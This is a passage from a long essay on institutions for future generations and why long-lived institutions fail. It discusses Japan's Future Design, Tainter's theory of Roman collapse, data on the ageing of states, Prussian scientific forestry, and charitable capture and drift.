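In the Japanese sharing game, groups that talked face to face were more than twice as likely to leave money for later groups when one member spoke for later generations. Extra votes on behalf of later generations helped only a little. Perhaps someone arguing aloud for future people is harder to ignore than an extra vote. The groups with extra votes didn't talk face to face, though, so the comparison isn't exact.

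The town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, tried a method called Future Design in 2015 while planning for the coming decades. Some groups of residents discussed the town's future as themselves, and others imagined they were living there in 2060. The first groups concentrated on current problems and services, while the second paid more attention to strengths the town could build on over the long term. When the two sides negotiated a joint list of policies, more than half of the chosen measures came from the groups speaking for 2060. The mayor later declared Yahaba a Future Design town and set up an office to continue the work. Other municipalities, including Suita and Matsumoto, have held similar discussions.

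The method changes what people say and recommend, at least during the session, but its effect on what towns spend is less clear. Participants know what the organisers hope to hear, and someone told to speak for people living in 2060 may recommend sacrifices that they would resist as a taxpayer. It would help to follow several towns for 20 years, including some that hadn't used the method, and compare how well they maintained their pipes and bridges.

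### The United Nations and the European Union

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as part of its Pact for the Future. Governments promised to take later generations into account in their policies. The declaration isn't a treaty, so it creates no binding obligations, and nobody can use it to bring a complaint against a government that ignores it. The General Assembly is due to review progress in 2028.

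In December 2024 Glenn Micallef became the first European Commissioner responsible for intergenerational fairness, and the Commission asked him to prepare a strategy. A Commission strategy can lead to new laws, but it doesn't bind member states by itself.

Offices and laws for future generations have been easier to agree on than most measures. Elizabeth Dirth of the Zoe Institute, a think tank, calls the language of future generations "a unifying force" in The Progress Playbook's *Lessons from Wales future generations law* (2025). That may be because people of different political views care about their descendants, but it is also easier to agree on a phrase that doesn't specify who will have to pay.

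### Who can speak for people not yet born?

The democratic case for such bodies is that the people who will live longest with a decision have no vote on it. Caney notes that they can't campaign or protest either. The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill argue in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* that governments need better information about the distant future and stronger reasons to act on it. They propose research institutes within government, formal assessments of how policies would affect future generations, and citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot, to consider those generations' interests. They would eventually like parliaments to have a separate house for this purpose. Members chosen by lot wouldn't have to seek re-election, so they would have less reason to favour quick results.

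MacAskill has also suggested giving younger people's votes more weight, since they will live through more of the future. It isn't obvious that this would help people not yet born. Replies to *Institutions for Future Generations* cite mixed evidence, including research suggesting that older people discount the future less than younger people.

Guardians can't ask future generations what they want, and can easily attribute their own politics to them. This matters less for some decisions than for others. People in 2150 will almost certainly want clean water and working sea walls, but nobody knows whether they will want a motorway. When a motorway was proposed at Newport, ministers who supported it and a commissioner who opposed it both claimed to be following the Future Generations Act.

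One of the replies suggests letting future people judge the present through a security that the government would give every citizen. It would pay out in 100 years, and the amount would depend on how highly people then rate the decisions of the past century. Citizens could sell it in the meantime, so they would gain from anything that improved the expected rating. Another reply points out that if taxpayers fund the payout, people who own the securities will give high ratings and everyone else will give low ones, whatever they think of their ancestors.

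Unelected guardians also raise a problem of legitimacy. Democracies already let judges strike down laws and central bankers set interest rates, but a central bank has a fairly narrow task. Almost any policy affects future generations, so a guardian with a veto could intervene in almost anything. In Wales, ministers also appoint the commissioner whose job is to hold them to account.

A body that can only advise needs much less democratic authority, because elected politicians can overrule it, but for the same reason it may achieve little. It may do harm if a government can point to its commissioner as proof that it is planning ahead instead of paying for a sea wall. Some useful powers lie between advice and a veto. For example, an independent auditor could publish, before each election, how much maintenance a council had skipped and what it would cost to catch up. The auditor wouldn't need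 to know what people in 2150 will want, and voters who already favor prevention would at least learn whether their council was doing it.

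## Why do long-lived institutions fail?

An office for future generations depends on a parliament, a treasury and courts, and these can fail too. Most long-lived states had already survived several droughts, plagues or invasions before the one that is often blamed for ending them. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the archaeologist Tim Kohler says outside shocks are often "just triggers" whose effects depend on what is happening inside a society. If so, explaining why a state ended requires finding out what had weakened it beforehand.

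### The rising price of solving problems

The best-known general answer comes from the anthropologist Joseph Tainter. His book *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) defines collapse as a rapid and substantial loss of an established level of complexity. Complexity here means things like specialised jobs, layers of officials and central control. The loss must happen within a few decades to be rapid, and the complexity must have lasted more than a generation or two to be established. The fall of the empire of Charlemagne's family doesn't count as a collapse, because the empire never became established.

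He argues that societies usually deal with problems such as bad harvests, hostile neighbours and unrest by adding something, like a granary, a garrison or a tax office. They try the cheap and effective solutions first, so later ones tend to cost more and achieve less. Suppose a kingdom's first 1,000 soldiers stop nine raids in ten. The next 1,000 cost just as much but can stop only the remaining raids. Eventually most new spending only keeps things as they were.

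Tainter thinks this makes collapse likely in two ways. The society spends its reserves on running costs, so it has nothing left for an emergency. And people who pay more tax for worse roads and weaker defences begin to see advantages in breaking away, or stop caring whether the state survives.

Losing reserves greatly lowers a state's chance of long-term survival. A state that can survive anything short of a 1-in-500-year disaster has an 82% chance of lasting a century. If its reserves shrink until a 1-in-50-year disaster would destroy it, the chance falls to 13%. The disaster that ends it may look like the cause of its failure, although the same disaster would have done little harm a century earlier.

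A new source of energy can postpone the problem. Modern societies found one in coal and oil, while ancient ones usually had to conquer their neighbours. Conquest brings the largest gains at the start, when the victors seize treasure that took generations to accumulate. Afterwards they have to govern the new province and defend a longer border.

### Rome's bills

Rome's early conquests were very profitable. In 167 BCE, Rome seized the Macedonian treasury and stopped taxing its own citizens. Annexing Pergamon, in what is now Turkey, doubled the state's budget to 200 million sesterces, and the conquest of Syria helped raise it to 340 million. But Augustus, the first emperor, largely ended the expansion, and most of his successors were short of money. When Trajan resumed large-scale conquest around 100 CE, the plunder apparently didn't cover the cost of his campaigns.

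Roman emperors rarely borrowed, and tax rates were hard to raise in a crisis, so from Nero onwards they often put less silver in the coins. A plague that began in 165 killed up to a third of the people in some areas, while wars with Germanic tribes were using up the treasury's surplus. Between 235 and 284 the empire had at least 27 recognised emperors and nearly broke up.

Diocletian and Constantine rescued the Roman Empire by making it more complex. Diocletian divided power among four rulers, each with a court, and may have doubled the number of officials. The army grew from about 300,000 men before 235 to about 650,000 by the end of the fourth century. Taxes rose, although plague and war had left fewer people to pay them. Romans now paid more than their ancestors had for roughly the same security, which was also less reliable. In the fifth century, overtaxed peasants in the west put up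 little resistance to the invaders.

### How would anyone measure this?

Tainter acknowledges that he can't test his theory with numbers, because no ancient society that collapsed kept the necessary records. The figures that do exist can also mislead. The rise in soldiers' pay, for example, is weaker evidence of rising costs than it seems, because the silver content of the denarius was falling. The last column adjusts for this by multiplying pay by silver content, but does not account for changes in the coin's weight.

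| Emperor | A legionary's yearly pay | Silver in the coin | Pay in pure-silver denarii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augustus (27 BCE–14 CE) | 225 denarii | Nearly pure | About 220 |
| Domitian (81–96) | 300 denarii | 91% | 272 |
| Septimius Severus (193–211) | 400 denarii | 58% | 233 |

Severus's soldiers were paid a third more coins than Domitian's but received less silver in total, so the pay rises up to that point mostly made up for the debasement of the coinage. The growth of the army is better evidence of rising costs, although historians still argue about its size in the fourth century.

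Benefits are harder to measure than costs, since nobody counted the invasions that a garrison deterred. The theory therefore risks becoming circular, with a society's collapse taken as proof that its returns were falling. In *Growth and Decline*, Roman and Palmer (2019) modelled Rome's rise and decline mathematically, using army size and the debasement of its coins. Such a model can show that the theory is internally consistent, but it still needs a measure of what Romans gained from their spending.

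The eastern half of the empire is a serious problem for Tainter's argument. It had the same expensive institutions, yet it outlived the western half by nearly a thousand years. It was richer and in some ways easier to defend, so wealth and geography may explain as much as complexity does. The historian Peter Heather, in *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005), also points to archaeological evidence that farming was thriving in many provinces in the fourth century. He attributes the collapse more to the Huns, who drove other peoples across the frontier, and to the growing strength of Rome's neighbours.

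Diocletian's reforms also kept the western empire going for almost two more centuries. Cutting the army in 290 to improve its marginal return might have lost the empire by 300. Tainter's theory is more persuasive as an account of why Rome had so little to spare when the fifth-century invasions came than as proof that complexity doomed it.

### Do states age?

If states use up their reserves as they get older, old states should be more likely to end than young ones. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues tested this in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023) with survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. They found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off.

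Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, describes the data in Bangladesh Post's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The main sample was 324 states that existed between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE. A second database of 291 political units gave a similar result, as did an analysis that left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived because families quarrel over the succession. The researchers used both early and late estimates where historians disagree about dates.

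Other studies have found no ageing. An earlier analysis of 42 empires concluded that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at 200. Harper's *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* reports the same result for 87 civilisations, with a constant risk of about 0.35% a year, at which half would be gone after roughly 200 years. But Harper counted survivors at intervals of about a century, which leaves very few data points in the period when Scheffer and colleagues found the risk rising. Their larger sample makes their result more credible, but the question isn't settled, and nor is it for businesses. *The mortality of companies* describes one theory that ageing firms accumulate rules that make change expensive, and another that a firm's risk of closing hardly depends on its age.

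The measured risk should also fall with age because fragile states tend to end sooner, leaving a larger share of sturdy ones. Suppose half of all new states are fragile, with a 2% chance of ending each year, and half are sturdy, with a 0.2% chance. The average risk starts at 1.1%. After 200 years, about 2% of the fragile states and 67% of the sturdy ones are left, so the average risk has dropped to 0.25% even though no state has changed. This sorting can't produce the early rise that Scheffer and colleagues found, but it could produce the levelling off. Individual states might keep getting weaker while the loss of the weakest ones holds the average risk steady.

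### What counts as an ending?

The biggest weakness of the data is that they group very different endings together. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) explains that a state's end date may mark the breakdown of its whole society, a change of political system or just a new ruling elite. Rome's change from republic to empire was a change of political system, yet Rome's most powerful centuries followed it. Tim Lenton, another of the researchers, told the University of Exeter that some past societies survived crises and lived much longer, but had to reinvent themselves. Whether such a society looks long-lived in the data depends on whether someone recorded its reinvention as an ending.

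Conquest is different again because it depends partly on a state's neighbours. In a computer simulation described in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World*, 30% of states collapsed from within and the rest were conquered by growing rivals. The largest empires all collapsed from within, since no neighbour was strong enough to conquer them. These proportions come from the model's assumptions, but they show how a single curve for the risk of ending could mix two unrelated processes.

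We also can't tell from a state's age what made it fragile. Scheffer and colleagues list growing complexity as a possible cause, alongside environmental damage, inequality and institutions that exploit the population. Tainter's theory about complexity predicts their result, but so do the other explanations.

Recovery from shocks gives better evidence of the cause. Kemp cites studies finding that the populations of Europe's first farmers and of the Pueblo peoples of the American Southwest recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks just before each collapse, as we would expect if reserves were running out. A society today could look for the same slowdown by checking its records to see whether repairs after a storm take longer than they used to.

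### A forest reduced to timber

A long-term plan can also fail while the state behind it is functioning well. The political scientist James Scott opens *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with the scientific forestry that developed in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Officials wanted a steady income from timber, so they needed to know how much wood a forest held and how fast it grew. They measured sample plots, drew up tables for a standard tree and multiplied to get estimates for the whole forest.

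Then they changed the forest to suit the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and replaced mixed woodland with rows of same-aged trees of a single species, often Norway spruce. This made the forest easy to count, manage and fell. The first crop grew so well that foresters in other countries copied the method.

Scott cites an estimate that output fell by 20 to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first generation had drawn on soil built up by the old forest's fallen leaves, dead wood, fungi and insects. Foresters had left these out of their tables because they weren't timber. The even-aged rows were also easily damaged by storms and by pests that specialised in spruce. Foresters later tried to replace some of what they had removed by hanging up nesting boxes and introducing ant colonies.

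This plan had accurate records, a long horizon and officials who stuck to it for generations, but its records left out things the timber depended on. Spruce takes about 80 years to mature, so the foresters who designed the system were dead before the second crop revealed their mistake. Until then, the system appeared to be working by every measurement. The officials who overrode Bali's water temples made a similar mistake, but it became clear after a few bad harvests.

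Scott's story is somewhat one-sided. Many German forests were badly overused before the foresters arrived, and the plantations restored tree cover and supplied a lot of wood. Some of the later decline may have had other causes, such as villagers raking up leaves for their animals' bedding. Still, planting one species was risky, and drought and bark beetles have killed large areas of German spruce since 2018.

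### Why planners still need simple records

Planners still have to simplify. Nobody can design a sewer by getting to know every household. An engineer needs the number of people, the amount of water each one uses and the slope of the ground, and can ignore nearly everything else about the city.

In public health, a simple record can reveal what local knowledge misses. When cholera struck London in 1854, the physician John Snow compared deaths in houses supplied by two water companies, whose pipes often ran down the same streets. One company took its water from a part of the Thames polluted by sewage, and its customers suffered 315 deaths per 10,000 houses. The other had moved its intake upstream, and its customers suffered 37 per 10,000. Snow needed only the address of each death and the name of the water company to find this pattern, which residents couldn't have seen from their own homes.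 Scott himself gives the example of the US Centers for Disease Control, whose standard reports from hospitals helped it identify Legionnaires' disease and AIDS.

Snow's record worked because it contained what he needed to answer a single question. The foresters used theirs to redesign a living system, which is much riskier because whatever the record leaves out may disappear. They could have kept some old mixed woodland in each district for comparison. They would have given up a little timber, but the comparison might have shown that the soil was changing before the second crop failed.

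### Capture by insiders

Institutions can also go wrong while their daily work continues. One way is capture, in which the people who run an institution use it for their own benefit.

The Hospital of St Cross in Winchester is a well-documented case. A bishop founded it in the 1130s to house 13 poor men and feed 100 others every day. In 1696 its master and residents signed an agreement that let the master keep whatever was left after customary payments. In 1808 the bishop made his son Francis North, later Earl of Guilford, master. North held the job for more than 40 years and took a large income from the hospital's estates. In 1853 a judge condemned the 1696 agreement as a breach of trust.

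Throughout this time the residents still had their lodgings, so a visitor might have noticed nothing wrong. The problem showed in the accounts, where the charity's income could grow without increasing what the poor received. Tracking the share of spending that reaches the people an institution is meant to serve can reveal capture. Someone outside the institution needs to see the figures, because insiders have a strong incentive to call the arrangement customary.

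### Drift from the founding purpose

An institution can drift from its founders' intentions without anyone doing wrong, as reasonable changes accumulate.

King Henry VI founded Eton College in 1440 to give 70 poor boys a free education. The statutes also allowed a few boys from richer families to attend. Paying pupils brought in money, so the school took more of them, and by the nineteenth century they heavily outnumbered the scholars. The school then awarded the 70 scholarships by competitive exam, which favoured families who could afford to prepare their sons for it. Eton now charges more than £50,000 a year.

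The school still educates about 100 of its roughly 1,300 boys free of charge, which is more than Henry asked for. Whether it has kept to its purpose depends on whether one judges it by the number of free places or by what most of the school does.

Because drift happens in small steps, comparing this year with last year won't reveal it. A better check is to compare today's beneficiaries with those described in the founding document, perhaps every 25 years. Not all drift is bad, since a founder's purpose can become pointless or unjust, but the comparison lets people decide whether they want the change rather than discover it afterwards.

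### Lock-in

An arrangement that is expensive to replace can outlast everyone who had a reason to choose it. In the 1890s, Tokyo's electricity company bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second, while Osaka's bought American ones that ran at 60. Each choice was sensible at the time. Japan's grid is still split between the two frequencies, and power can cross between the halves only through converter stations. When the earthquake and tsunami of 2011 knocked out power stations in the east, those converters could carry only about one gigawatt, a small fraction of what the Tokyo region had lost.

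A useful test is to ask what people would choose if they were starting again. Nobody would now design a national grid with two frequencies, but every new appliance and power station makes changing an existing one more expensive. Knowledge also makes change harder. Rosenbaum (2021), in *Mental models and institutional inertia*, argues that rules such as those of a language work only because people share an understanding of how to use them. The rules and the understanding then stabilise each other, which is useful day to day but hinders reform.

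People may also stick with an arrangement because they think everyone else supports it. *Institutional dynamics and learning networks* (Poon, Flack and Krakauer, 2022) models institutions whose public standing changes more slowly than individual opinions, so they can resist change for a long time and then switch suddenly. It cites research which found that many Americans had come to support gay marriage but kept quiet because they thought most people opposed it. An anonymous survey can detect this kind of lock-in, which should be much easier to escape than the kind built into power stations.

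Long persistence alone doesn't establish lock-in. Ptolemy's astronomy, one of Poon and colleagues' examples, lasted about 1,500 years. Church authority helped protect it, but for most of that time nobody had a rival theory that predicted the planets' positions much better.

### The institutions nobody studies

In *The Living Company* (1997), Arie de Geus, a former planner at Shell, described a study of 27 companies that were older than Shell. They tended to be careful with money, alert to changes around them and tolerant of experiments, and to have a strong sense of identity. These traits may help companies last, but the study can't show that they do, because it didn't look at companies that had closed.

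Suppose 1,000 charities open in the same year. Of these, 900 have a written charter and 100 don't, and 5% of each group are still open after 300 years. That leaves 45 charities with charters and five without. Charters made no difference in this example, but a researcher who studies only the survivors will find that 90% have one and may conclude that charters make charities last. To learn whether charters help, the researcher also has to know how many of the closed charities had them. Elinor Ostrom's work on shared pastures and fisheries is more convincing than most studies of survivors partly because she also examined failures.

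Failed institutions are harder to study because they leave fewer records. Survivors keep their archives and pay for official histories, while a bankrupt charity's papers may be thrown away. Disasters are also remembered selectively. People in Central Europe remembered one great flood of the 1340s and forgot the others.

The data on states probably also leave out many that collapsed early. Kemp's dataset includes only states whose institutions could work without depending on a ruler's charisma, which would usually exclude a kingdom that fell apart when its founder died. Many other short-lived states may have left no trace. These omissions would make young states look safer than they were, and could therefore explain some of the "benefit of youth" that Scheffer and colleagues found.

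### Surviving and succeeding

Even a complete list of failed institutions would not show which plans worked, because an organisation's lifespan does not measure its plan's success. The Swedish navy outlived its plan to build warships from the oaks of Visingsö. The Hospital of St Cross kept housing residents during the decades when its master was taking much of the money.

An institution can also end because it has succeeded. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, recorded the last natural case in 1977 and declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign then wound down. In a dataset of lifespans, it would look like an organisation that survived for only about 13 years.

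The American charity now called the March of Dimes was set up in 1938 to fight polio. It faced the same situation after a vaccine it had helped to fund proved effective in 1955. It had a large staff, thousands of volunteers and a talent for raising money, so in 1958 it took up birth defects. That was probably a good use of what it had built, but its history since then is not evidence about its original plan, which had already succeeded.

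A study of long-term planning needs at least two dates for every case: when the organisation ended, and when people achieved its aim or stopped pursuing it. The second date is harder to find, especially if the founders never said what success would look like. A town that sets up a fund to protect itself from the sea could write down how much flooding it will accept and how long the protection should last. Later councils could then check whether the fund was providing that protection, instead of taking comfort in its survival.
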